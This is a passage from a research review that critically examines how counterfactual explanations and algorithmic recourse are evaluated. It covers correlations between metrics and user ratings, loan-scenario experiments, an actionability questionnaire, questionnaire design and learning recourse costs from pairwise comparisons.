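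Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. That conclusion depends on the direction of the rating scale. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number is a good rating. The researchers don't mention reversing the scale before computing the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, these findings all mean the opposite.

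| Correlation | If they reversed the scale | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score, all datasets (positive) | People preferred counterfactuals with a higher trust score | People preferred counterfactuals with a lower trust score |
| Sparsity and proximity, mushrooms (negative) | People preferred fewer and smaller changes | People preferred more and larger changes |
| Completeness, obesity (positive) | People preferred changes to influential features | People preferred changes to other features |

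The average ratings in the paper seem to be on the original scale. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, and heart disease, which has the most technical features, has the highest average on every question. On the original scale, this means people found the explanations fairly easy to understand and liked the ones about heart disease least, which makes sense. On a reversed scale, it would mean people struggled to understand the explanations and liked the most technical ones best. The researchers may still have reversed the ratings only for the correlations, as their interpretation requires. Until they clarify this, the study isn't good evidence that people like small changes or that they dislike them.

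The direction of the scale doesn't affect the size of the correlations, so they were still weak overall and differed between datasets. Some of the differences may be due to chance. Seven metrics, six ratings (including the combined score) and three datasets give 126 correlations, and about six of these would be significant at the 5% level even if no metric were related to any rating. Because the ratings overlap, such false positives would tend to occur together.

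### Predictions worse than the average

A combination of metrics might succeed where single metrics fail. Liedeker and colleagues tested all 127 possible combinations with five types of statistical model. They used cross-validation, in which a model learns from four fifths of the explanations and then predicts the ratings of the remaining fifth. They measured its success by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

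where *yᵢ* is the actual rating of explanation *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the predicted rating and *ȳ* is the average rating. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are only as good as guessing the average every time. It is negative if they are worse than that.

Suppose three explanations have ratings of 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3. Guessing the average, 2.1, for all three gives squared errors of 0.04, 0 and 0.04, a total of 0.08. A model that predicts 2.2, 1.9 and 2.2 has squared errors of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, a total of 0.14. Its R² is 1 − 0.14/0.08 = −0.75. R² can't be negative when ordinary linear regression is tested on the data it was fitted to, but negative values are common on new data because the model may have learned noise.

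Linear regression had an average R² of −1.25, so its squared errors were more than twice as large as those from always guessing the mean. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can fit curves, did best but still averaged −0.47.

These numbers may make the metrics look slightly worse than they are. Common software computes R² separately for each fifth of the data, comparing the model's predictions with the average of that fifth, even though the model was trained without that fifth. This lowers R² a lot when each fifth has only five or six explanations. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, always guessing the average of the other four fifths would give an R² of about −0.4 for 30 explanations and −0.6 for 25. If Liedeker and colleagues computed R² this way, the random forests did about as well as such guessing, which is still a poor result for the metrics but doesn't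 mean that they mislead.

The paper illustrates the results with one case, predicting satisfaction with the explanations about heart disease, where the best random forest used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33. Liedeker and colleagues call this case representative, but random forests did much better in it than they did overall, with an average R² of 0.07 compared with −0.47. The 0.33 is also the best of 127 attempts, so it is probably partly due to luck.

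Adding metrics did not reliably improve predictions. In the same case, random forests predicted best with three or four metrics and worse with more. Linear regression improved slightly up to four metrics and then got much worse. Liedeker and colleagues suggest that the metrics do not provide complementary information. They may be right, but a regression with seven metrics fitted to only 20 explanations would probably predict badly even if each metric contributed something.

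In Domnich and colleagues' analysis of CounterEval, people's ratings of specific qualities, such as feasibility, predicted satisfaction far better than automated metrics did. But the comparison is unfair to the metrics, since the same participants rated both those qualities and their satisfaction.

### What the study could not detect

With 30 explanations, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 but only about a 36% chance of detecting one of 0.3. Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge that they could reliably find only large effects within each dataset. They argue that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use. This is reasonable, but a metric with a correlation of 0.4 might be useful, and the study could easily have missed it.

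Individual participants also agreed little about which explanations were good. Averaging the ratings of 24 people reduces this noise but does not remove it. If people's satisfaction ratings of a single explanation have a standard deviation of 0.9, the average of 24 ratings has a standard error of 0.9/√24 = 0.184. The average satisfaction ratings of the 85 explanations had a standard deviation of only 0.28, so noise would account for (0.184/0.28)², or about 43%, of the variation between them. Even a perfect metric could then explain only the other 57%. The standard metrics explained far less than that, so noise is probably not the only reason they predicted satisfaction poorly.

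Using a single method may also have weakened the correlations. Because the method searches for small, typical changes, the study may have included few distant or bizarre counterfactuals, which people would have rated much lower. The metrics may still be able to identify terrible explanations even if they can't distinguish between fairly good ones.

The study's biggest limitation for this report is that it did not cover actionability. Liedeker and colleagues did not ask participants whether anyone could make the changes, and none of the metrics they used was meant to measure this. They name actionability as a topic for future work, since it may influence how people judge explanations. We therefore can't tell from their results whether proximity predicts actionability, or whether a measure of actionability would predict satisfaction better than proximity does.

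### Advice for the participants themselves

*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) had already studied advice that people could imagine following. Its participants were 362 Japanese employees who were interested in a car loan and had no other loans. They imagined applying for a loan of a third of their annual income and submitted 16 facts about themselves, including education, position, working hours and English test score. Two weeks later, they all received a rejection and five recommendations.

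The researchers drew the recommendations from a pool of 3,683 other people's profiles. For each participant, they chose one of the profiles that differed from the participant's in the fewest features, one of those at the smallest distance from it, and three at random. Participants saw a recommended profile next to their own and read that the lender would have approved them with that profile. The recommendations changed anywhere from one feature to more than ten.

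Participants rated each recommendation from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and on whether they would carry it out to get the loan. Tominaga and colleagues call the first rating acceptance.

People can accept an explanation as a reasonable basis for a past decision without being willing to make the change it describes. The applicant at the made-up lender might find it reasonable that the lender prefers people with more education, but refuse to study for two years to get a loan for a van. People can also be willing to act on an explanation they don't accept. If the lender would approve anyone who opened a savings account there, the applicant might open one the same day and still think that not having one is a ridiculous reason to refuse a loan.

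### Small changes that people don't believe

Tominaga and colleagues fitted curves that allowed for differences between participants. The curves for acceptance were flat, so neither the number of changes (p = 1.00) nor distance (p = 0.347) predicted it. Both metrics did predict willingness to act (p < 0.001), which was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes became larger, and then levelled off.

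The participants' comments suggest why small changes didn't make better explanations. One participant, who was advised to telework for two to four hours a day instead of zero to two, commented "Almost same" and gave the recommendation the lowest possible rating for acceptance. Another, who would have needed a university degree instead of a junior college one, wrote "That's it?" and gave a rating of 2. A third participant's recommendation had ten changes, including a promotion from ordinary employee to company president, and the participant gave it a 7 because "The career is too different".

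These reactions make sense if people judge how close the applicant was to approval by the size of the change. The instructions said that the AI kept the changes as small as possible, so a long list implied that the applicant was far from qualifying, while a short one implied that the lender had refused them over something minor.

The sceptical participants were also right, since an extra two hours of telework would not have changed the decision. Tominaga and colleagues used a fixed, undisclosed rule that rejected any loan larger than a quarter of the applicant's income. Someone who earned ¥6 million and asked for ¥2 million would have needed to earn ¥8 million or borrow no more than ¥1.5 million. The recommendations mentioned neither option, because the researchers left income out of the profiles so that people would not react to it alone. They based the recommendations on people who earned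 at least a third more than the participant, but showed only how those people differed in other ways.

Most of the recommendations were therefore not valid counterfactuals for the rule that decided the applications. This has little effect on willingness to act, since participants had been told that the plans would work, but it matters more for acceptance. People may have rejected small changes because the features were irrelevant to a loan. A small change in income might have seemed much more reasonable than a small change in telework. The experiment shows that a short distance can't make an irrelevant reason convincing, but it doesn't rule out that distance sometimes affects acceptance.

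Willingness was low throughout, averaging about 2.6, between "no" and "slightly no". This may be one reason willingness levelled off. Someone who already refuses to make six changes can't refuse twelve much more strongly, even if twelve would be twice as hard. Distance could therefore still reflect effort where it no longer predicts willingness.

The comments about willingness were closer to what designers expect. One participant, who needed to go from less than a year with their employer to between one and three years, rated their willingness at 6 and explained, "All I have to do is wait a little". Counterfactual A for the made-up applicant also requires only waiting.

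### Changes that passed the rules but were impossible

All the recommendations followed rules the researchers wrote in advance. For example, participants' education, position, years of service and experience could rise but not fall. The researchers also left out features such as gender and birthplace. Even so, participants said that 72 of the 1,810 recommendations (4%) included at least one change that was impossible for them.

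This is direct evidence that general rules miss obstacles in people's lives, and 4% is probably an underestimate. The analysis excluded recommendations with any change that the participant called impossible, so the participant who would have had to become company president must not have called any of the changes impossible. The questionnaire asked whether each change was impossible, and some people may have missed that "yes" meant they could not do it. Others may have taken "impossible" literally. Someone who cares for a parent in Osaka could move to Tokyo in theory, and may therefore answer "no".

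Tominaga and colleagues removed the 72 recommendations before analysing the ratings, so their curves show how willing people were to make changes they had not ruled out, and cannot show whether distance helps to identify impossible ones. The low average rating suggests that unwillingness was a much more common obstacle than impossibility. A metric that checks only whether changes are possible would pass most of these recommendations, although few people wanted to follow them.

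### When proximity is informative

In both experiments, proximity was a poor predictor of whether people found an explanation good. It had almost no correlation with the quality score across the three datasets, and none with acceptance in the loan scenario. The agreement is informative because the studies differed so much. One used average ratings of cases unrelated to the raters, and the other used individual ratings of advice based on the raters' own profiles.

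Proximity helps predict willingness to act, but mainly for small changes. This gives some support to the usual approach to generating recourse, which is to look for the nearest counterfactual. That approach tends to produce the kind of advice people are most willing to follow, as long as someone has excluded absurd changes.

It is a weaker argument for comparing methods by their average distance. Suppose willingness stops falling at a distance of 2. One method gives two applicants advice at distances of 0.2 and 8, and another at 3 and 4. The second method has the lower average (3.5 compared with 4.1), but only the first gives anyone advice close enough to raise their willingness. The share of recommendations below the threshold would be a better score here. Tominaga and colleagues similarly recommend setting firm upper limits on distance. But each set of features would need its own limit,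 because adding or rescaling a feature changes all the distances.

Any single limit would also be wrong for some people, because participants differed significantly in how willing they were to act overall and in how much distance affected their willingness.

### Newer evidence

One result suggests that a different distance could predict acceptance after all. *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection* (Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima, 2025) proposed a distance that keeps features unchanged if they are irrelevant to the decision. It identified these features by their correlation with the decision, by their importance for predicting it, or by asking users. In data from a loan scenario, minimising the new distance made recommendations more acceptable, and asking users worked particularly well.

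This fits the idea that people objected to irrelevant changes more than to small ones. But asking users was partly bound to succeed, since people who think telework is irrelevant to a loan will find advice about telework unreasonable. Asking them could also hide the reason for the decision if a lender's model depends on something applicants consider irrelevant.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) came closest to replicating the 2024 experiment in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, but they used language models instead of people. They could not get the original materials, so they generated 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants from the German Credit dataset. They asked 14 language models to imagine being the applicant and rate how willing they would be to carry out each plan. All 14 tended to give higher ratings to plans at a smaller distance, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. Unlike in the original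 experiment, every plan reversed the decision of the model that had rejected the applicant.

The result is in the same direction as the one for people but supports it only weakly, since the language models may simply have learned that smaller changes sound easier. Kenny and colleagues also asked whether each plan was a reasonable explanation but analysed only the answers about willingness, so they did not test the more surprising finding that distance had no relationship with acceptance. They also decided after the fact to leave sparsity out of their main analysis, because a count of changed features treats small and large changes alike.

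Even a metric that predicted people's opinions perfectly could pick the wrong explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments about reapplying for an internship. Participants always liked reason codes least. These codes list the features that counted most in the decision. Yet people who saw reason codes succeeded about as often as people who saw a single counterfactual, and they succeeded sooner when the counterfactual's advice clashed with circumstances the algorithm didn't know about.

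## How can actionability be measured by asking people?

The usual metrics are a poor guide to what people think of an explanation, so researchers may have to ask people whether they could act on it. Choosing the question is hard. If a questionnaire uses the word "actionable" without explaining it, one person may take it to mean that the explanation lists actions, another that the actions are realistic, and a third that they would be willing to take them. An average of their answers then has no clear meaning.

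### Seven statements

Singh and colleagues define actionability in terms of whether people can identify actions that would change the decision, and they split this definition into seven statements for people to rate. They based the statements on work from four fields where researchers had already tried to measure whether people can use what they read.

Patient education has a checklist, PEMAT, for judging whether patients can understand a leaflet and work out what to do. Its items include whether the material identifies at least one action and helps patients break it into steps. An instrument from management research covers whether acting on a finding would be legal and cost-effective, and whether the finding takes the circumstances into account. Questionnaires on shared decision-making measure how satisfied patients are with a medical decision and how confident they feel about making one.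 A study of online security advice measured perceived actionability by how confident people were and how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult the advice seemed.

From these, Singh and colleagues collected 22 questions on eight topics. They dropped or changed the ones that overlapped, judged which of the rest were relevant to explanations of automated decisions, and reworded those from the user's point of view, ending up with seven statements on five topics. All seven refer to "information" rather than an "explanation" to avoid influencing the answers.

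| | "The information …" | What it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | "is clear and easy to understand" | Clarity |
| Q2 | "helps me understand the reason(s) for the decision" | Understanding of the decision |
| Q3 | "is relevant to my personal circumstances" | Fit with the person's situation |
| Q4 | "is socially appropriate" | Respect for the person's values, without condescension |
| Q5 | "allows me to identify and correct any misunderstandings of my personal situation" | Chance to correct errors |
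| Q6 | "allows me to identify at least one feasible action to achieve my desired outcome" | Existence of a realistic way forward |
| Q7 | "allows me to break down any action into explicit steps" | Knowing how to proceed |

Only Q6 and Q7 concern actions directly. Someone who agrees with Q6 has found an action in the explanation, thinks it is feasible and expects it to work. If someone disagrees, the researcher can't tell which of these is missing. None of the statements covers willingness, and only the word "feasible" relates to the time, disruption and difficulty covered by the security study's questions.

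Q5 covers correcting a decision-maker's mistake, which most definitions of recourse leave out. *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) quotes a job seeker whom an employer had rejected three times for a manager role. The recruiter wrongly believed that this person had never managed people. A counterfactual about management experience would have been useless as career advice, but it would have shown the job seeker which mistake to correct.

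### Explanations that name the steps

To test the tool, Singh and colleagues needed explanations that differed in actionability. One type came from their earlier work on directive explanations. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, define a directive explanation as

$$(x, c, \pi, f, y, y')$$

where *x* is the person's current features, *c* the counterfactual, *f* the model, *y* the current decision and *y′* the desired one. The new element is *π*, a policy that specifies which action to take in each state on the way from *x* to *c*.

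They propose to find the policy with a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when actions may fail. The planner needs a list of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the effort each action takes. Suppose the applicant at the made-up lender needs $5,000 more income. Asking for overtime takes one month of effort and succeeds half the time, while looking for a better-paid job takes three months and succeeds 80% of the time. If the applicant can keep trying, the expected effort is 1/0.5 = 2 months for overtime and 3/0.8 = 3.75 months for a new job, so the planner recommends overtime. For someone whose employer never pays overtime, the probability of success is zero and the planner would recommend looking for a new job instead, so a directive is personal only to the extent that the probabilities and efforts are estimated for that person.

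In the 2021 experiment, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, taking the actions from financial advice websites. They asked 54 online workers to act as loan officers and rank three explanations for each of 15 customers. One was a bare counterfactual, another added a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, and the third added a general one, such as reducing total debt. The researchers padded the bare counterfactuals with background information so that people would not choose by length alone.

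Of the 810 first choices, 49% went to the specific directive, 26% to the general one and 25% to the bare counterfactual. Preferences varied a lot between customers. For two of the refused customers, 38 of the 54 participants preferred the specific directive. For another, Evan, only 20 did, while 19 preferred the bare counterfactual. Evan earned $30,000 and would have needed $42,000, and the directives suggested changing jobs, finding a second job or getting a promotion. Many participants found this condescending or impolite, and one objected that Evan might not be able to increase his income at all. Q4 in the later tool is partly a response to such reactions.

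The participants were choosing what to send to someone else, so these results show what people consider suitable to tell a customer, not whether the customer could follow the advice.

### Testing the tool

To test the tool, Singh and colleagues compared directives and counterfactuals with prototypes, which describe a representative case from the data. They expected directives to be the most actionable and prototypes the least. They randomly assigned about half of 165 online workers to choose between explanations and the rest to rate explanations with the tool. Each participant saw cases about either credit or employee turnover. In one turnover case, a model predicted that Tanya, a 43-year-old who worked overtime and was very dissatisfied with her relationships with co-workers, would resign. Participants who rated turnover explanations imagined being the employee's supervisor, while those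 who rated credit explanations imagined being the applicant.

People in the first group saw two explanations of the same case and chose the more "actionable" one, without being given a definition. In both domains, they ranked directives above counterfactuals and counterfactuals above prototypes, and all these differences were significant. Each person in the second group rated one explanation of each type. The table shows the number of statements, out of seven, on which the ratings differed significantly.

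| Comparison | Credit | Employee turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Directive and prototype | 7 | 5 |
| Counterfactual and prototype | 4 | 4 |
| Directive and counterfactual | 2 | 1 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the ratings align with the choices, which is true when directives are compared with prototypes but much less so when they are compared with counterfactuals. Directives did better than counterfactuals on explicit steps (Q7) in both credit and turnover, and on understanding the reasons (Q2) only in credit. The Q7 result is unsurprising because directives list steps. Directives and counterfactuals did not differ significantly in either domain (p = 0.30 and p = 0.96) on whether people could identify at least one feasible action (Q6), the question closest to the tool's own definition of actionability.

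Even the difference on Q2 is doubtful, because its reported statistics are inconsistent. The paper reports p-values of 0.002 or less for all three comparisons between explanation types in credit. The largest gap in average rank is the sum of the other two, so p-values this low would imply a Friedman statistic (which measures how much the average ranks differ) of at least 48, but the paper reports 19.7. That figure would fit if directives and counterfactuals had received almost the same ratings and only prototypes had done worse. If so, Q7 is the only statement on which ratings of directives and counterfactuals clearly differed in either domain.

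The tool may not be the reason Q6 showed no difference. One participant said that a counterfactual may not list specific actions, but an average person knows how to improve a credit score. For such people, a counterfactual already contains a feasible action, and spelling it out adds little. The first group may have taken "actionable" to mean "containing actions". Singh and colleagues left the word undefined because any definition would have favoured their own view. That is reasonable, but it makes the choices a weaker standard for judging the tool, though they call the choices effectively a "ground truth".

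The design also made differences harder to detect in the ratings. People who chose between explanations compared two for the same case, while people who used the tool rated each type on a different case. If someone rated a directive for one applicant higher than a counterfactual for another, the reason may have been the applicants rather than the type of explanation. With only about 40 people per domain, this noise could easily hide a small difference.

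The bigger gap for evaluating counterfactuals is that the test compared types of explanation without varying how feasible the advice was. It can't show whether a counterfactual that requires another degree would score lower on the tool than one that requires a slightly smaller loan. Half of the cases had favourable outcomes, so in those there was no unfavourable decision to reverse. Supervisors also had to rate whether information about Tanya was relevant to their own personal circumstances. Unsurprisingly, that statement did not distinguish any of the explanation types in the turnover cases.

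### A catalogue of possible actions

Q6 shows whether people think they have found an action, but not which one. An applicant might agree with Q6 because they plan to ask for a smaller loan, complain to a regulator or apply to another bank. The catalogue of 60 actions by Mansi and colleagues could help evaluators be more specific, because it links the actions to 12 kinds of information.

The researchers conducted 14 interviews, which lasted 72 minutes on average. Doctors imagined using an AI system to decide on a drug dose, and teachers imagined using one to place students in computer science courses. Both groups looked at a mock screen and described what they would do with each piece of information. The researchers sorted the actions into three types: 30 mental actions, such as recognising options; 13 that use the AI system, such as correcting data; and 17 in the outside world, such as consulting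 a colleague.

One of the 12 kinds of information is how different inputs would lead to different outcomes, which a counterfactual provides. The participants wanted this information to know the possible outcomes, change a decision about what to do, or ask for help with the system.

To use the catalogue, an evaluator writes down in advance which action each piece of information should lead to, then checks whether people report that action. Mansi and colleagues illustrate this with a system that helps child-welfare workers decide which cases to investigate. Its developers might expect a risk score to make workers change their decisions. If few workers report doing so and most want to consult a colleague first, the developers know they were wrong and might add information about how colleagues handled similar cases. In a survey, the developers could show people a mixed list of actions and ask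 them to select or rank those the explanation made possible.

For a letter from the made-up lender, such expectations might look like this. The thresholds are invented.

| Information in the letter | Expected action | The expectation fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The lender would approve a loan of $12,500 | Apply for the smaller amount | Fewer than 40% of recipients select this action |
| Age counted most against the applicant | Check the date of birth on file | Most recipients with a wrong date of birth do not notice it |
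| A named employee can review the decision | Ask for a review | Recipients who think the decision is wrong do not select this action |

This is more informative than an average rating, because the lender can see which part of the letter isn't working. The thresholds are arbitrary, but the lender has to choose them before seeing the answers, so it can't call every result a success.

The catalogue needs trimming before anyone uses it for recourse, because the doctors and teachers interviewed were not the people affected by the decisions, and most of the actions they mentioned were mental ones, including getting frustrated with the system. They mentioned mental actions about 2,190 times, compared with 200 times for actions within the system and 270 for actions in the outside world. If an evaluator counted all of these equally, nearly any explanation that provoked a reaction would be actionable,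 including one that gave a rejected applicant a useful understanding of the decision but didn't help them get the loan.

### In general, for me, and would I?

Many studies have room for only one or two questions, so the wording matters even more. For example, the feasibility statement that Domnich and colleagues analysed is about whether the suggested actions are practical in general, while Q6 in the tool is about what is feasible for the person answering. Participants in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* said whether they would carry out the plan.

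A person can answer these questions differently about the same advice. Suppose the applicant at the made-up lender needs a $15,000 van for work this year, could get weekend shifts and would take them, and has no time to study.

| Counterfactual | Could people generally do this? | Could I do this? | Would I do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two years older | Yes, by waiting | Yes | No, I need the van now |
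| B: $5,000 more income | Often | Yes | Yes |
| C: loan $2,500 smaller | Yes | No, if it has to pay for the van | No |
| D: one more level of education | Often | No | No |

A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that all four are fairly actionable, though this applicant would act on only one. With only the third question, the researcher would learn that A, C and D fail, but not why. The reason matters because if an applicant can't manage with a smaller loan, the lender could suggest something else, whereas there may be nothing wrong with advice that an applicant could follow but prefers not to.

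Counterfactual C also shows that "could I" is ambiguous. The applicant could truthfully answer yes, since they are able to ask for less. The question has to include the purpose, for example by asking whether $12,500 would be enough for what the applicant wants to buy. Questions about feasibility also need a time limit, since A and D are feasible if the applicant has several years but impossible if they need the loan this month.

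Researchers should also avoid putting several ideas into one statement. In the scale by Langer and Valera, participants rated whether it would be easy for them to "successfully apply for a loan in the future". A participant may disagree because the advice is hard to follow, or because they don't trust the bank to approve them even if they follow it.

People should be able to answer that they don't know. Liedeker and colleagues offered this option alongside a four-point scale without a midpoint. The option is particularly useful for questions about feasibility, because an applicant may not know whether their employer would agree to more hours. On a five-point scale without it, they would probably choose the middle, and the researcher would mistake their uncertainty for moderate feasibility.

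### Who should answer

Recipients know things about their lives that lenders and researchers don't, such as whether a grandmother could look after the children during a weekend shift. So they are the best people to ask whether they could make a change and whether they would. But annoyance at being refused a loan can lower their ratings, and they may not know what the lender accepts. For example, an applicant might say a higher income is impossible without realising that the lender counts overtime.

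Bystanders are easier to recruit, and all of them can rate the same explanation, but they have to guess at the recipient's circumstances. In the 2021 experiment by Singh and colleagues, one participant chose explanations by how feasible each strategy seemed, and wanted to know how much extra income the customer could put towards the loan. Bystanders can judge whether an explanation is clear and polite, and they will notice advice that nobody could follow, but they can't tell whether Evan could get a second job.

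Experts are most useful for judging whether the advice would work and whether it would do harm. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that recommends intensive outdoor running to an 80-year-old with a heart condition, to reduce the risk of diabetes. The patient might be able and willing to try this, and so rate it highly on both questions, but a doctor would reject it. In lending, a debt adviser could spot the side effects of changing jobs.

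It therefore makes sense to divide the questions between these groups. Researchers who can recruit only bystanders should describe the result as general feasibility, not as actionability for the recipient.

Asking real recipients doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though. After interviewing job seekers, Bhattacharya and Verbert tested an AI system that gives applicants feedback on their profiles. The 20 active job seekers in the test found it significantly more actionable than traditional hiring methods. But employers often give rejected applicants hardly any reasons, so almost any specific advice would have done well in this comparison.

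### Choosing or rating

In a paired choice, people see two explanations and pick the more actionable one. This is easy to do and avoids the common problem that some people rarely use the ends of a rating scale. The test of the tool suggests that paired choices can also reveal small differences.

However, a paired choice always has a winner. If the applicant had to choose between advice to earn $50,000 more and advice to become ten years younger, the income advice would probably win, although the applicant could follow neither. The researcher could add the option "neither", or ask for a rating after each choice. Paired choices also take much more effort when there are many explanations. Comparing all pairs of *n* explanations takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 choices, which is 6 for the four counterfactuals here but 435 for a set of 30.

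Ratings are better for deciding whether an explanation is good enough to send. A developer deciding between two methods can rely on people's choices between explanations, but a lender who wants to know how many applicants have a realistic option needs ratings or yes-or-no answers.

### When raters should agree

Researchers often check the quality of ratings by how much the raters agree. For rankings, they can use Kendall's *W*, which they get from the Friedman statistic by

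$$W = \frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of people and *k* the number of things they rank. *W* is 1 if everyone has the same order and 0 if the average ranks are all equal. In the test of the tool, *W* was 0.51 for the choices in credit and 0.37 in turnover. For ratings of whether there was a feasible action (Q6), it was 0.20 and 0.31. So people agreed only moderately about which type was more actionable, even where the average differences were significant.

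For categories, such as realistic and unrealistic, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two debt advisers each call 80 of 100 recommendations realistic, and they give the same answer on 80 of the 100. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = only 0.375, despite the 80% agreement.

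Mansi and colleagues report a kappa of 83.5% for two researchers who sorted quotations from the interviews. This high agreement shows that two people can apply the catalogue's categories consistently, but users may still disagree about what an explanation lets them do.

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on what the raters are judging. If two experts disagree about whether the lender counts overtime, at least one of them is wrong. If two bystanders disagree about whether Evan could earn more, they may be imagining different lives for him, and more details about him might reduce the disagreement. But if two recipients give different answers about whether they themselves could earn $5,000 more, both may be right. A researcher who discarded questions with low agreement would then lose the questions that capture personal differences.

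For recipients, a better check is to ask the same person twice. If an applicant says they could work weekends and two weeks later says they couldn't, either their circumstances have changed or the answer isn't reliable. Singh and colleagues had each participant use the tool only once for each type of explanation, so we don't know how stable the ratings are.

### Should the answers become one score?

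Singh and colleagues analyse each statement separately, because a high rating on one could hide a low rating on another. Invented ratings from 1 to 5 for two letters show how this could happen. The first letter says that age was the main reason for the refusal. The second says that the lender would approve $12,500, which this applicant can manage with.

| Letter | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Average |
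|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age was the main reason | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| A smaller loan would be approved | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.7 |

The two letters have the same average, but the first helps the applicant understand the decision and check the file, while the second helps them get a loan. Averaging faithfulness and actionability has the same problem.

Averaging makes sense when several questions measure the same thing, such as three differently worded questions about whether the applicant could work more hours, because random errors partly cancel out. It makes less sense when each question measures something different that the applicant needs. An applicant who can't tell what to do, can't do it, or won't do it will not get the loan, however well the explanation scores on the other two.

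In that case, the researcher should count the people who pass every question, because the separate results are not enough to work out that number. If 80% of applicants pass each of four questions, the share who pass all four could be as high as 80%, if the same people fail every question, or as low as 20%, if different people fail each one.

A researcher who keeps the questions separate has seven results and can emphasise whichever one favours their method. They can prevent this by naming the most important question before collecting any data. For recourse, Q6 would be a natural choice.

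### A questionnaire for the loan applicant

The following example is untested. Suppose the lender's letter states that it would approve a loan of $12,500 and that applicants can change the amount online. The letter also lists the data the lender used. Recipients then answer six questions.

| Question | Answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What, if anything, will you do now about the loan? | Free text | Whether they can identify an action |
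| 2. Is any of the information about you wrong? | Yes, no, don't know | Whether they have something to correct |
| 3. Would $12,500 be enough for what you want to buy? | Yes, no, don't know | Feasibility for this person |
| 4. How hard would it be for you to apply again this month? | 1 (very easy) to 5 (impossible) | Effort |
| 5. Would you apply for $12,500? | 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) | Willingness |
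| 6. Do you understand why we refused your first application? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) | Understanding, reported separately |

The open question comes first because the later ones suggest an answer to it. If the applicant writes that they will look for a cheaper van, the evaluator can be fairly sure they understood the option and found a use for it. For a counterfactual about income, question 3 would instead be whether the applicant could earn $45,000 a year within six months, and questions 4 and 5 would change to match. A loan officer would check separately that an application for $12,500 would succeed.

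Before relying on the answers, the lender should test the questions on volunteers. Some would receive the letter above, and others a version that offers a loan of only $500, which is too little for a van. If the two groups answered question 3 alike, the question would be useless for comparing real explanations. The test by Singh and colleagues had no such comparison. The lender could also ask some of the volunteers the same questions again two weeks later.

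Suppose 100 real applicants then respond. In answer to question 1, 90 name an action that fits the letter, 45 say that $12,500 would be enough, and 40 choose 4 or 5 for willingness. If 35 meet all three conditions, the lender can report that 35% consider the advice usable and say they would follow it, but not that they will. The separate figures show what to improve. Most people understood the letter, but 55 needed more money than it offered, so the lender should look for a different counterfactual for them. Simplifying the letter's language would achieve little. If only 30 people had named a suitable action but 80 had said that the smaller loan would be enough, the lender could keep the offer and rewrite the letter.

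## Can a metric learn what each person can and will change?

A questionnaire can show whether an applicant could use one counterfactual. If they couldn't, the lender has to find another and ask again. The lender could instead learn a cost function for the applicant from a few answers, then use it to score thousands of counterfactuals the applicant has never seen.

Few people can directly put a number on how hard a feature is for them to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, point out that people find it hard to say how many times easier their address is to change than their income, but much less hard to say which is easier. They therefore ask only for comparisons and calculate the numbers from them.

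### From choices to costs

The calculation uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. It gives each feature *f* a strength *β*, which here means how easy the feature is to change. The probability that someone finds *f* easier to change than *g* is

$$P(f \succ g) = \frac{e^{\beta_f}}{e^{\beta_f} + e^{\beta_g}}$$

If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50%. Suppose the applicant at the made-up lender chooses ten times between changing the loan and changing their income, and picks the loan eight times. The odds are 8 to 2, so the loan's strength exceeds income's by ln 4 = 1.39.

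The same researchers had already used the model in *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020), which proposed surveying experts and computing a single set of costs for the whole population. There *β* is the difficulty of a change, while in the 2024 paper it is the ease and the cost is −*β*, so anyone who mixes up the two versions will recommend the hardest changes.

Some comparisons of single features are pointless, such as whether race or national origin is easier to change. The 2024 paper therefore lets people choose between whole recommendations. If someone prefers a recommendation that changes the loan and their age to one that changes their address and income, the method records four pairwise results, with the loan and age each ranked above both address and income. Age may be ranked too high, because the person may have chosen the recommendation only for the loan. Such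 errors should shrink as people compare more combinations.

Ranking the features by how easy they are to change would not be enough to choose between recommendations, as Rawal and Lakkaraju show with this pair. One recommendation changes the loan and age, and the other changes address and income. Suppose the values of *e*^*β* are 10 for the loan, 3 for address, 2 for income and 1 for age. The four probabilities that a feature in the first recommendation is easier to change than a feature in the second average 0.55, so the first is slightly easier overall. If the values are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the ranking is the same but the average is 0.32, so the second is easier.

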